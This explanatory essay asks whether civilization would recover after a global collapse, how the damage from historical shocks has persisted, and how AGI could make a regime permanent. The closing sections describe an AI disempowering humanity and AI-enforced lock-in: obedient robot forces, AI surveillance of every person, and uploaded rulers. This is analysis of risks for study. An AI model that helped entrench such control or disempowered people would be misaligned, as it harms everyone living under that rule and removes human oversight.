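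Historical examples support both answers. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez describes how Japan kept out foreign technology for generations, then modernised very quickly after sending people to Europe to study it and bring pieces home. But people also lived among Roman concrete buildings after the empire fell, and by her account nobody put concrete to modern use until about 1800. Japan's visitors could watch working factories and talk to the engineers. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would be more like the builders in medieval Europe, though with far more written instructions.

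### Is there enough easy coal left?

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface. Later generations have burned the cheapest fossil fuels and mined the richest ores, so a second industrial revolution would begin with poorer supplies.

Metal is the smaller problem, because cities and landfills contain enormous amounts that survivors could salvage. Much of it is already refined, but some would be hard to reuse, since even medieval European forges often could not melt iron. Rodriguez thinks survivors could reach higher temperatures by building a crude kiln, firing better bricks in it, and using those bricks to build a hotter kiln.

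Energy is harder to replace. Baum and colleagues see promise in water power, which is fairly easy to harness and yields a lot of energy for the effort. They still expect later civilizations to be smaller than ours, mainly because of depleted fossil fuels, but say nobody can be confident about this.

Rodriguez is more optimistic. She cites a surface mine, in Montana as she recalls, that holds more coal than people used in roughly the first 60 years of the Industrial Revolution. She also notes that Brazil makes large amounts of charcoal from wood. She thinks humanity has enough easily reached fuel for at least one more attempt at industrializing, though perhaps not for a tenth.

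This shows that industry could start again, but reaching today's level would be harder because coal use grew enormously after 1830. A single mine is also useful only to people who can get to it, and many survivors of a northern nuclear war would probably live in the southern hemisphere, far from Montana. If survivors did find enough coal, they might burn so much that they caused severe climate change before they could build alternatives. Rodriguez agreed that being unable to move beyond coal was one of the most plausible routes to stagnation.

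In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also expects that humanity would re-industrialise even if it lost 99% of its people. But he worries that easily accessible coal is disappearing, and he sees this as another reason to stop burning it. Leaving that coal in the ground is one of the few ways people could improve the chances of recovery without knowing what kind of disaster to expect.

### Would scientific progress resume?

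A society can run steam engines for centuries without inventing anything better. Beckstead suggested that sustained progress may need four things:

- enough scientists with practical skills that are hard to learn from books
- enough talented students to learn from them
- inventors who can turn science into technology
- institutions that support all this work

Relatively few places have all four. A disaster that hit those places hardest might stall science for decades, or slow it to its pre-industrial pace, even if most of humanity survived.

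Rodriguez looked for essential knowledge that a disaster might wipe out and found little. The most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. A collapse might kill every brain surgeon, but many other people would still know that germs cause disease. Even if 99% of people died, many chemists with doctorates would survive. She expected the world to lose some critical skills completely only if deaths reached about 99.99%.

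Very small populations may also lose skills gradually. Most students end up less skilled than their teacher, so a craft declines unless there are enough learners for a few to surpass the teacher. Rodriguez mentions Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats and a group of Tasmanians who could no longer make fire. Books would slow this decline, but many would rot within years in humid places, so survivors would need to start printing again fairly soon.

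Survivors might also reject science because they blame it for the disaster. Rodriguez doubts that this could last everywhere, because scattered societies would develop different attitudes and those that adopted new technology would tend to become more powerful. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it is weaker if one government gains control of all the survivors.

Past disasters don't show whether civilization would recover from a collapse. Beckstead gives estimates that the Black Death killed 17–45% of the world's population, though MacAskill puts the figure at about a tenth. The 1918 flu killed 3–5%, and each world war no more than about 4%. Scientific and economic progress continued after all of them. But only the Black Death came close to the scale of a collapse, and it happened before rapid progress had begun, so it couldn't have interrupted it.

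A commenter on the GiveWell post noted that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped the survivors in Western Europe. Labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead accepted that this might be true but replied that a modern economy could respond very differently. Farming a field takes fewer workers than running a chip factory, and a peasant who inherited a neighbour's land could work it without a global supply chain.

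Hiroshima is a more recent example. The atomic bomb killed about a third of the population and destroyed or damaged 90% of the buildings, yet trains were running within about two days and the city regained its population within about a decade. This shows how quickly people can restore services when the rest of their country still works, which might not be the case anywhere after a global collapse.

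Beckstead's sapling analogy illustrates this lack of relevant experience. An inexperienced gardener may know that a damaged sapling will survive but not whether it will still reach its full height. Likewise, Rodriguez's evidence that humanity would survive a collapse is only weak evidence that it would resume its earlier growth.

The analogy is a good reason to reject probabilities of full recovery very close to 100%, but it doesn't show that permanent stunting is likely. Trees often regrow lost branches, and someone with no experience of saplings has little reason to expect permanent stunting either.

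### A second disaster during the delay

A long recovery leaves more time for other disasters to happen. Rodriguez's best guess is that regaining today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. Humans and their close relatives survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so a natural disaster would probably not drive the survivors extinct in that time. For example, if the natural extinction risk were one in a million per year, the chance of extinction over 2,000 years would be only 0.2%.

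The danger from people could be much greater. Beckstead notes that survivors could use and spread existing weapons even if they could no longer invent new ones. One commenter on Rodriguez's post worried that some groups would regain access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone restored treaties, reliable chains of command or ordinary policing. A partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one, because more of the weapons would still work. If these dangers raised the yearly risk of extinction to one in 10,000, the risk over 2,000 years would be about 18%.

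Civilization remains at risk after its technology returns because, under the definition in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a recovered civilization is close to being able to destroy itself again. For example, if it had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have a 59% chance of recovering from five in a row. The chance could be lower because each attempt uses up more fuel. Rodriguez considers such a repeating cycle one of the few ways natural disasters could eventually wipe out humanity.

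A delay might benefit humanity if the collapse set industry back further than science and social institutions, because people might then be wiser by the time they developed dangerous technologies. Beckstead doubted that this would outweigh the harm. He saw no reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than social progress, since it could disrupt the causes of both.

### What probabilities does the evidence allow?

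Direct extinction is the easiest outcome to put limits on. If a disaster leaves 800,000 people, the chance of extinction under Rodriguez's highest plausible failure rates is about 0.02% if they live in groups of 10,000 and about 17% if they live in groups of 100,000. If hundreds of millions survive, the chance should be far lower, unless a danger threatens all of them at once.

The range for industry is much wider. Once industry has disappeared everywhere, the chance that it never returns could reasonably be anywhere from a few percent, if Rodriguez is right about timing and fuel, to about half, as in the sketch by Baum and colleagues. These figures are judgements, not measured frequencies. The probability of permanent collapse also depends on how likely the disaster is to end industry everywhere. If that chance is 10%, the probability of permanent collapse ranges from about 0.5% (taking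 "a few percent" as 5%) to 5%. The 4% in the invented tree is therefore possible but fairly pessimistic for such a disaster, though it would be optimistic for one almost certain to end industry everywhere.

There is no comparable range for how society would develop. In "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers both extinction after a collapse and a permanent failure to recover unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse for future progress than today's.

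Baum and colleagues likewise expect any civilization that re-emerged to be different from the present one, but a different culture would not necessarily be worse. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how much moral value to assign to a recovery if the new culture is very different from ours and goes on to determine the long-term future. Someone who thinks present values are about average for a technological civilization might expect no loss of value, while Beckstead has more reason to expect one because he regards the social progress of recent centuries as unusually good.

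The answer could matter more than any uncertainty about coal or crops. In the tree, full recovery has a 70% probability and counts as no loss. If those recovered civilizations were on average 10% less valuable than the future they replaced, the expected loss from the catastrophe would rise from 10% to 17%.

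## Do disasters leave lasting marks on values and institutions?

Economists have studied whether slavery, forced labour and plague, all smaller in scale than a global collapse, did lasting damage to values and institutions. Some of the effects appear to last for centuries, although critics argue that many could be statistical accidents. It is also unclear whether a global disaster would leave later societies worse or better.

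### How could societies become worse?

In the GiveWell post, Beckstead listed the social gains of the last few centuries, including democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, women's equality and a decline in violence. He guessed that scholars agree even less about what caused these gains than about what caused industrialisation. A disaster might therefore stall or reverse the gains, especially if it hit the most open societies hardest.

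One possibility is that a closed culture takes root. Some societies reinforce openness and equality over time, and Beckstead thought others might reinforce the opposite values. To last, the closed culture would have to dominate the world, because open societies elsewhere could otherwise offer an example or a refuge. Every new generation would also have to accept it. Beckstead thought dominance might become easier as culture becomes more global. Acceptance is harder to guarantee, because attitudes can change quickly. In *Persistence*, a survey of the economic research, Voth (2020) points out that attitudes to homosexuality, corporal punishment and women's work have changed beyond recognition in about 40 years.

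Authoritarian states could also become stronger relative to open ones. If a pandemic did most of its damage in today's democracies, an authoritarian government might gain as much influence as the United States has now. Its dominance would last only if the regime survived every struggle over succession and no freer country overtook it in wealth or weapons. Advanced AI might help the regime both survive those struggles and stay ahead of its rivals.

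A disaster could also reverse the long decline in violence between states. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and Beckstead feared what a similar programme could do with later technology. Colin Rust, commenting on the post, noted that crises tend to cluster. The First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 flu and the Second World War. He recalled that world trade, by some measures, did not regain its prewar level until the 1990s.

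A temporary violent period could do permanent harm, because a single war could end in extinction. Beckstead made a similar point about irreversible technological mistakes. He thought people were significantly more likely to create a misaligned superintelligence if less capable scientists developed it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He had the same worry about genetic enhancement and geoengineering. Such a mistake could shape everything afterwards, even if the culture that made it disappeared within a century.

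### Marks that seem to last for centuries

The African slave trades gave people reason to distrust each other. Someone who feared capture could get guns and iron weapons by selling other people, so people were in danger from neighbours and friends as well as foreign raiders. In the 1840s, the missionary Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone. Kidnappers had taken about 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

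Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, tested whether mistrust caused by the slave trade survived. They combined a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries with estimates of the number of slaves shipped from each of 185 ethnic groups. People from heavily raided groups trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils less. When slave exports were higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), trust was lower by 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. This effect is modest, and they estimate that slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

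Nunn and Wantchekon tested whether traders had taken more slaves from groups that were already less trusting. They used distance from the coast, which affected how many slaves traders took. Africans whose ancestors lived near the coast are less trusting today. In Asia and Europe, which had no such trade, living near the coast makes no clear difference to trust.

They also separated the effect of the history of a person's ethnic group from the effect of the history of the place where that person now lives. The group's history mattered at least twice as much as the place's. This suggests that families carried mistrust with them when they moved, and that weak local institutions explain only part of it.

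Nunn and Wantchekon could not tell whether the mistrust is permanent. It may sustain itself, because distrustful people choose institutions with weaker enforcement, which makes cheating easier and gives their children more reason for mistrust. But it may also be fading. They cite research by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln on Germany, where 45 years of division left differences in attitudes that were expected to take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. The effects of a shock that lasted more than 400 years could easily still be visible a century after it ended, even if they are fading.

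The best-known study of forced labour is Dell (2010), *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made over 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. Dell compared districts on either side of the mita's old boundary, using only a stretch where altitude, ethnic makeup and earlier taxes were similar on both sides, so that the mita was the main difference between them. Almost two centuries after the mita ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

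Dell attributes the lasting damage more to land and roads than to culture. The Spanish had discouraged large estates in mita districts because estate owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, the owners of large estates had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal landholding in the mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles, which led to land seizures and rebellions. Later governments therefore helped prolong the damage, and different decisions might have ended it much earlier.

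Dell's account also shows how hard it is to guess which institutions will do lasting harm. She argues that powerful landowners, who might seem the more harmful legacy, shielded people from an even more exploitative state.

The third study, *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), follows antisemitism in German towns over almost 600 years. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in 1348–50, and people often blamed the Jews. The study uses attacks on Jews during the plague as a sign of medieval antisemitism. Towns with these attacks tended to have more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party, more deportations after 1933 and more attacks on synagogues. The connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

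This is evidence that hatred can persist, but not that the plague created it. If the attacks revealed antisemitism that was already there, the same towns might have been more antisemitic than others in the 1920s even without the plague.

### Could the patterns be due to chance?

All three studies compare places, and nearby places tend to resemble one another. Kelly, in *The standard errors of persistence*, argued that this can make chance patterns look like strong evidence. Suppose that, by chance, the north of a country is poorer than the south and also had more monasteries in 1400. A hundred northern towns would then provide closer to one piece of evidence that monasteries cause poverty than a hundred, because whatever made one town poor probably affected the others too.

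In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) measured the problem with a simulation. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each two made-up values, one "historical" and one "modern". The two values were unrelated, but each was similar in neighbouring towns, as real data often are. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. In the simulation, a standard test that ignored the resemblance between neighbours gave significant results 38% of the time.

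Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 well-known studies of persistence. They first removed broad geographical patterns, such as a steady change from north to south. Then they treated the remaining data as a few large blocks, usually four, instead of hundreds of separate places. Only two of the 30 results were still significant.

The table shows what happened to one result from each of the three studies. The percentages are *p-values*, the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong.

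| Study | Result retested | Original method | Simple geographical trend added | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn and Wantchekon | Trust in neighbours | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 58% |
| Dell | Household consumption | 0.1% | 32% | 19% |
| Voigtländer and Voth | Nazi vote share | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7% |

Nunn and Wantchekon had already applied Conley's 1999 correction for resemblance between neighbours, and it barely changed their result. But Conley and Kelly found that this correction is too weak when places resemble each other over long distances. Their retest also added controls for three regions of western Nigeria, so the 58% reflects those controls as well as the new statistical method.

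Voth, who had a stake in the argument as a co-author of the study on antisemitism, replied to the first version of Kelly's criticism, from 2019. He objected that Kelly had tested only the simplest calculation in each paper and ignored later ones that added controls. In a study of Protestantism and education in Prussia, for example, random noise did better than the real explanation 56% of the time in the simplest calculation, but only 1% of the time when Voth included all the controls. He also complained that Kelly had tested only one of the five measures of antisemitism. On another measure, attacks on synagogues, noise did better only 2% of the time.

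Conley and Kelly's version uses each study's full set of controls, which answers the first objection, but the p-value for the Prussian study still rises to 12%. They again tested only one result from each paper, so the second objection remains. From Dell's paper they chose household consumption, although she had said her household survey was too small for very flexible methods. Her data on children's heights cover about four times as many districts.

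The stricter test can also miss real effects. With only four blocks of data, an estimate has to be at least 3.2 times its standard error (its typical margin of error) to count as significant, compared with about twice in an ordinary large study. In Dell's case, the p-value falls from 19% to 6% as the number of blocks rises from three to five. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result means these data can't settle whether history has an effect, not that it has none.

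The size of an effect matters for a score, as well as its statistical significance. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. An analyst using Dell's 25% loss to estimate the damage bad institutions can do should probably allow for a much smaller number.

Published studies may also overstate how common persistence is. Voth points out that economists rarely publish papers showing that a historical influence has disappeared. By the logic of the study on antisemitism, places that persecuted witches should have worse attitudes to women today. Voth knew of no paper showing this, and suspected that researchers could not find the link.

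### When the marks fade

Other places recovered quickly from enormous shocks. Voth reports that Davis and Weinstein found that even the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not significantly change the location of economic activity in Japan. Bombs do not remove the advantages of a good location, so people had reason to rebuild in the same places. This is encouraging evidence about cities but weak evidence about values, because a city can regain its people and factories under a very different government.

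Kaliningrad shows how easy it is to mistake a lasting economic pattern for lasting values. Until 1945 it was the German city of Königsberg. After the Second World War, the Soviet authorities expelled the Germans who had not fled, and Soviet citizens moved in. Fritsch and colleagues found that the industries with many self-employed people in 1925 still had many in 2010. They suggested that the new residents had learned that small businesses could succeed there and passed the idea on. Voth finds this hard to believe, because half a century of state ownership came in between. He thinks geography and the repaired factories explain the pattern better. If he is right, it survived an almost complete change of population without any values being handed down.

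Values pass only partly from parents to children. In a German study by Dohmen and colleagues, parents' attitudes to trust and risk explained 7–11% of the variation in their adult children's attitudes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. If parents were the only influence and each generation kept 30% of its parents' difference from the average, less than 1% would remain after four generations. Other influences, such as schools, churches, neighbours or laws, must therefore help sustain attitudes that last for 600 years. Voth adds that family influence over several generations may be stronger than this simple calculation implies.

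Old grievances can also return after they seem to have disappeared. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683, but for most of the 20th century the affected towns were no more right-wing than others. Ochsner and Roesel found that they became more right-wing after 2005, when a far-right party campaigned against Turkey joining the European Union and revived memories of the attacks. A researcher who compared only the locations of the attacks with recent votes might have wrongly concluded that the hostility had lasted for centuries.

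If values and institutions are very hard to change, a disaster may fail to change them in the first place. Voth describes research showing that descendants of China's pre-revolutionary elite still have more education and higher earnings than average, despite the Communist Party's efforts to prevent this. The attitudes that researchers attributed to Communism in East Germany may also partly predate it. Before 1945, the region had lower church attendance, more women in paid work and more Communist voters than the west.

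A disaster causes lasting damage only if it can easily make a society worse in ways that later generations cannot easily repair. This could happen if a large enough disaster pushed a society into a trap of mistrust and weak institutions, and nothing of similar force ever pushed it out. The historical studies are consistent with such traps, but they don't show that any is permanent.

### Could a disaster make the future better?

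The Black Death, which raised wages and weakened serfdom in Western Europe, seems to have had both good and bad effects. According to a Wikipedia account that Rust quoted, women and younger sons benefited especially. The higher living standards were temporary, and peasants faced hunger again when the population grew, but feudalism never recovered. People also used the plague as a reason to murder their Jewish neighbours. In 1350, it would have been hard to predict even whether the plague's long-run effect would be good or bad.

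A collapse can also free people from old mistakes. After the Roman Empire fell, Britain lost almost all its cities, while French towns survived on their Roman sites. Michaels and Rauch found that when urban life revived in the Middle Ages, British towns were more likely to form in places with good access to the sea or rivers. French towns stayed in worse locations because nobody was willing to pay to move them.

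A disaster might also serve as a warning, although Beckstead's example of the 1918 flu suggests people would learn mainly about disasters of the same kind. He thought hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely large loss to suffer for better preparation, even against those disasters.

Soeren Mindermann, another commenter, thought the flu was a poor example because it did not result from countries failing to cooperate. A disaster that did might teach them to cooperate in general. Governments built the League of Nations and the United Nations after wars, for example. But Beckstead doubted that the lesson would carry over to other problems. Failures of cooperation have contributed to many devastating wars, and he saw little sign that those wars had made countries better at cooperating on problems like climate change. A new institution may not prevent even the next disaster of the same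 kind, as the League did not prevent the Second World War.

Mindermann also defended the idea that a delay could give humanity time to mature. At best, survivors might get a few hundred extra years, in which society could improve as much as it has in recent centuries. Beckstead accepted that this was possible, but he expected civilization, on its current path, to be reasonably well prepared for future dangers, so a major disruption could increase the risk more than it could reduce it. His conclusion depends on that optimism, and Mindermann noted that people who expect society to be unprepared when dangerous technologies arrive may see much more value in a delay.

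The most radical argument is that modern civilization does more harm than good, because of how it treats animals, the environment and traditional cultures. Beckstead disagreed, and added that people could correct many of these problems with far less harm than a global disaster would cause. That is a good reason not to welcome a disaster, but scoring one also depends on whether people would make those corrections without it. If they probably wouldn't, and a recovered society would treat animals much better, someone who gives great weight to animals could reasonably expect a gain.

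Beckstead admitted that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally. His best argument is that present conditions are unusually favourable by historical standards, so survivors whose institutions were more typical of human history would probably be worse off than people are today. But the outcome should be compared with the future that would have happened without the disaster. If today's institutions were going to decline anyway, even a fairly poor replacement might be an improvement.

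### How to score an uncertain direction

Suppose every recovered civilization in the invented tree is either 10% better or 10% worse than the future it replaces. If both outcomes are equally likely, they cancel out and the expected loss stays at 10%. The loss rises to 11.4% if the worse outcome has a 60% chance, and falls to 8.6% if the better one does.

The historical evidence is far too imprecise to distinguish a 60% chance of harm from a 40% chance. Beckstead's reasons support leaning towards harm, but an analyst should show how the score changes under the opposite assumption. The assumption matters more when the possible changes are larger. With changes of 50% in either direction, moving from even odds to a 60% chance of harm would add 7 percentage points to the expected loss.

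Even if a disaster's expected lasting effect is zero, people may still be able to improve the outcome afterward. A civilization that is certain to recover fully has the same expected value as one with even chances of ending up 10% better or 10% worse. But in the uncertain case, raising the chance of the better outcome from 50% to 60% would increase the expected value of the future by 2%. This uncertainty is a reason to study which institutions survivors should protect, even for someone who has no idea whether the disaster was harmful on balance.

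### From six centuries to a million years

Even if every study of persistence were correct, the effects they found would span only a tiny part of the future. In the earlier example of a million-year future, a change must last 100,000 years to count as lasting under Ord's suggested cut-off. The antisemitism that Voigtländer and Voth traced lasted about 600 years. If life were 20% worse for 600 years and then returned to normal, the loss would be only about 0.012% of the future's value.

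Extending historical trends doesn't help much in estimating effects over thousands of years. Voth reports that differences in countries' average incomes in 1500 explain about 20% of the variation in 1998. If that share fell to a fifth of its previous level every 500 years, the original differences would explain only about one ten-millionth of the variation after 5,000 years. But there is no good reason to expect such a steady rate. Some influences disappear much faster, and a trapped society might never escape.

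These regional results are also hard to apply to the whole world because the studies measure how far one place lags behind another, so they cannot detect damage that affects everyone equally. After a worldwide disaster, there might also be no healthier society to trade with, learn from or move to. Old hatreds seem to have weakened faster in German cities with more trade and immigration, so damage to the whole world could last longer than the regional studies suggest.

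A short-lived mark matters much more if people make an irreversible choice while it lasts. Suppose that a disaster makes life 20% worse for two centuries, and that values and institutions then recover. The loss would be about 0.004% of the value of the million-year future. Now suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that people make an irreversible choice during those centuries, and that their damaged institutions lead them to a future 20% worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen. The expected loss from that choice is about 5%, more than a thousand times as much. The chance that such a choice comes soon could therefore affect the score far more than how long mistrust lasts.

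## How could AI make a worse course permanent?

A sceptic can accept every historical study of persistence and still expect the damage to fade, because they think the wars, reforms and inventions of the next million years will surely undo whatever one disaster did to a society. Extinction is the exception, because nobody would be left to undo it. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view *persistence scepticism*. If it is right, almost no disaster that civilization survives does lasting damage, and people who care about the far future should just try to keep civilization alive.

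An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. People who think it hopeless to predict how good any surviving civilization will be therefore have no long-term reason to stop such an AI, a conclusion many of them would dislike. MacAskill makes this point in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

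He also doubts that human extinction is as final as the sceptic assumes. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. Human extinction would then score about 25% on a scale where clean extinction scores 100%, and the harsher future, with a permanent loss of 30%, would be slightly worse.

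### How long would the damage last?

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, built a model that makes the sceptic's objection precise. People do something that puts the world in one state instead of another, such as a free society instead of one with a hereditary ruling class. Their action matters until some later event puts the world in the same state whatever they did. Tarsney assumes that these events happen at a constant average rate, r per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is

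e^(−rt)

and the difference lasts for 1/r years on average. A 1% yearly chance of reversal gives an expected duration of 100 years. A chance of one in a million gives a million years.

The difference between the two futures would end if an uprising overthrew the ruling class, or if a similar class took over the free society that would otherwise have existed. The yearly chances of these two events add up. If the ruling class has a one-in-a-million chance of falling each year, but the free society would have a one-in-10,000 chance of being taken over, the difference lasts only about 10,000 years.

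The table applies the model to the harsher future. In this illustration, humanity has a million equally valuable years ahead, and each year under the ruling class is 30% worse.

| Chance of reversal per year | Expected duration in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.004% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
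| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99% | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 99.9% | 19% |
| Zero | Permanent | 100% | 30% |

At one in a million, the loss is 19% because the future in the example ends after a million years, and the ruling class holds power for about 63% of that time on average. If the future lasted a billion years, the same rate would give a loss of only 0.03%. Lasting damage therefore matters on the scale of extinction only if its expected duration is a large part of humanity's future. Even a regime that lasted ten thousand years, far longer than any government in history, would barely affect the score.

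Tarsney used the model for a different comparison, between spending $1 million on reducing the risk of extinction and spending it on public health, where it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about what the money can achieve, reducing the risk does more good if civilization spreads to other stars and r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year. If civilization never leaves the solar system, r has to be below about 1 in 83 million. The difference is so large because the number of stars reached by a steadily expanding civilization grows with the cube of time, so most of the value comes late. Over part of the range of r, making r ten times smaller makes the spending about 10,000 times as valuable.

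He chose extinction as his example because it is easy to quantify, but he notes that the model also applies to political institutions and moral values.

Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty matters more than any single estimate. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the ruling class has a 1% chance of falling each year, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is one in a million. Averaging the two rates still gives about 1%, which implies a loss of 0.003%. The analyst should instead average the losses in the two cases, which gives about 0.19%, more than 60 times as much. Almost all of that loss comes from the unlikely case in which the regime is nearly permanent.

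Tarsney finds the same pattern. The spending on extinction risk is worth at least 47 times as much as spending on public health if there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilization will settle the stars and, in that case, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. He warns that such conclusions depend on small probabilities of enormous outcomes, and many people think these should not decide what they do. This worry is smaller if there is a specific, reasonably likely way for r to become very low.

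### Why regimes end

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as a weak point in the blog's series arguing that this century may be the most important in history. The series had claimed that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but its treatment was hand-wavy and supported only by some informal notes from the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then wrote a long report on the subject, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argue that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

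Their report lists four reasons why governments have failed to last:

- Foreigners intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it.
- Leaders and citizens grow old and die, and their successors want different things.
- New technologies favour new values. Farming encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
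- Soldiers, officials or ordinary people rebel.

The rates of these events add up, so removing one may not make a regime last much longer. Suppose four events each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The total is about 4%, and the regime lasts 25 years on average. If its leaders stop dying, the total falls to 3% and the average rises only to about 33 years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which similarly found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both may be right, since a party can stay in power while its beliefs change with each new leader.

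To last a million years, a regime must reduce the combined chance of everything that could end it to about one in a million per year. Human rulers have never had the means to reduce it that far. MacAskill compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually stops.

### How AI could remove each cause

If the ruling class in the harsher future acquires AGI and wants its constitution to last forever, it first has to record what it wants. Written laws do this badly, because once the lawmakers are dead, nobody can ask them what they would have thought about a new technology. A stored AI system that had discussed the constitution at length with its founders could answer such questions. If engineers learn to copy human brains into computers, the founders could also store copies of themselves.

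Digital records also don't have to decay. If three copies of a file each have an independent 1% chance of an error in the same place, a majority of them will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With nine copies, this happens about once in 80 million cases. Engineers have more efficient ways to prevent errors than storing extra copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this part of their argument as solid.

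The regime would then store backups of its AI systems, and of everything needed to rebuild them, in many places, so that no local accident could destroy them all. Ord has estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A regime run by AI should face a lower risk, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking the sun, and computers can run on nuclear power.

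An AI system that works for centuries will learn things its founders never knew, and its values may shift as it learns. The regime could guard against that shift by restarting the original version and asking it to judge the newer one's actions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever it had to interpret the US Constitution. For an important decision, the regime could restart many copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agree.

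The regime could then enforce the constitution by building every police and military robot to obey it and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. Unlike past rulers, the regime wouldn't depend on soldiers who could refuse to shoot. With far more AI systems than subjects, it could also afford to assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost very roughly $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected that price to fall a long way.

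MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship may be content with it, rather than secretly hating it as people imagine. Most new minds will probably be AI systems that someone designs, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A regime that can create contented subjects doesn't need to spy on them. Even in a free society, moral progress could stop if each generation made sure that the next one shared its views.

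The rulers themselves might not die. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also edit their own minds. A zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and would then never want to reverse the choice.

New technology would also be less of a threat to the regime. AI systems could help the regime predict and manage many of the technology's effects, and civilization may eventually discover almost everything there is to discover.

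That leaves outsiders, and a world government has none apart from aliens. If several powers survive, they might still divide up the stars and keep their shares indefinitely, as in the earlier example of lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. The distances are huge, an attacker would struggle to hit a target light-years away, and a defender could surround itself with clouds of dust and threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division might favour whoever arrived first, was richest or wrote the rules.

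The division could also come early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. A country or company that seized that energy could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources without fighting anyone.

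### How ten years of power could become permanent

A ruler doesn't need all of this at the start. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who secures power for 10 years and uses that time to find a way to hold it for 20 more. AGI arrives within those 20 years, and the dictator uses it to make the regime permanent. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, because each period of secure power is long enough to prepare a longer one.

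Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every decade. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. Now suppose the regime plans for 10 years, then 20, then 40, doubling each time, but still has a 10% chance of falling in each period. It then has about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods it needs to pass a million years. If the chance of falling also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling, and most of the danger comes in the first few decades.

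This affects how to score a survived catastrophe. If a pandemic brings to power an authoritarian government that seems likely to last a few decades, the government's expected duration depends heavily on whether AGI arrives during that time. MacAskill thinks people may already have passed the point where such a process could begin. His more hopeful example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States leads in developing superintelligence and builds those values into the institutions that follow, its founders will have shaped the very long run.

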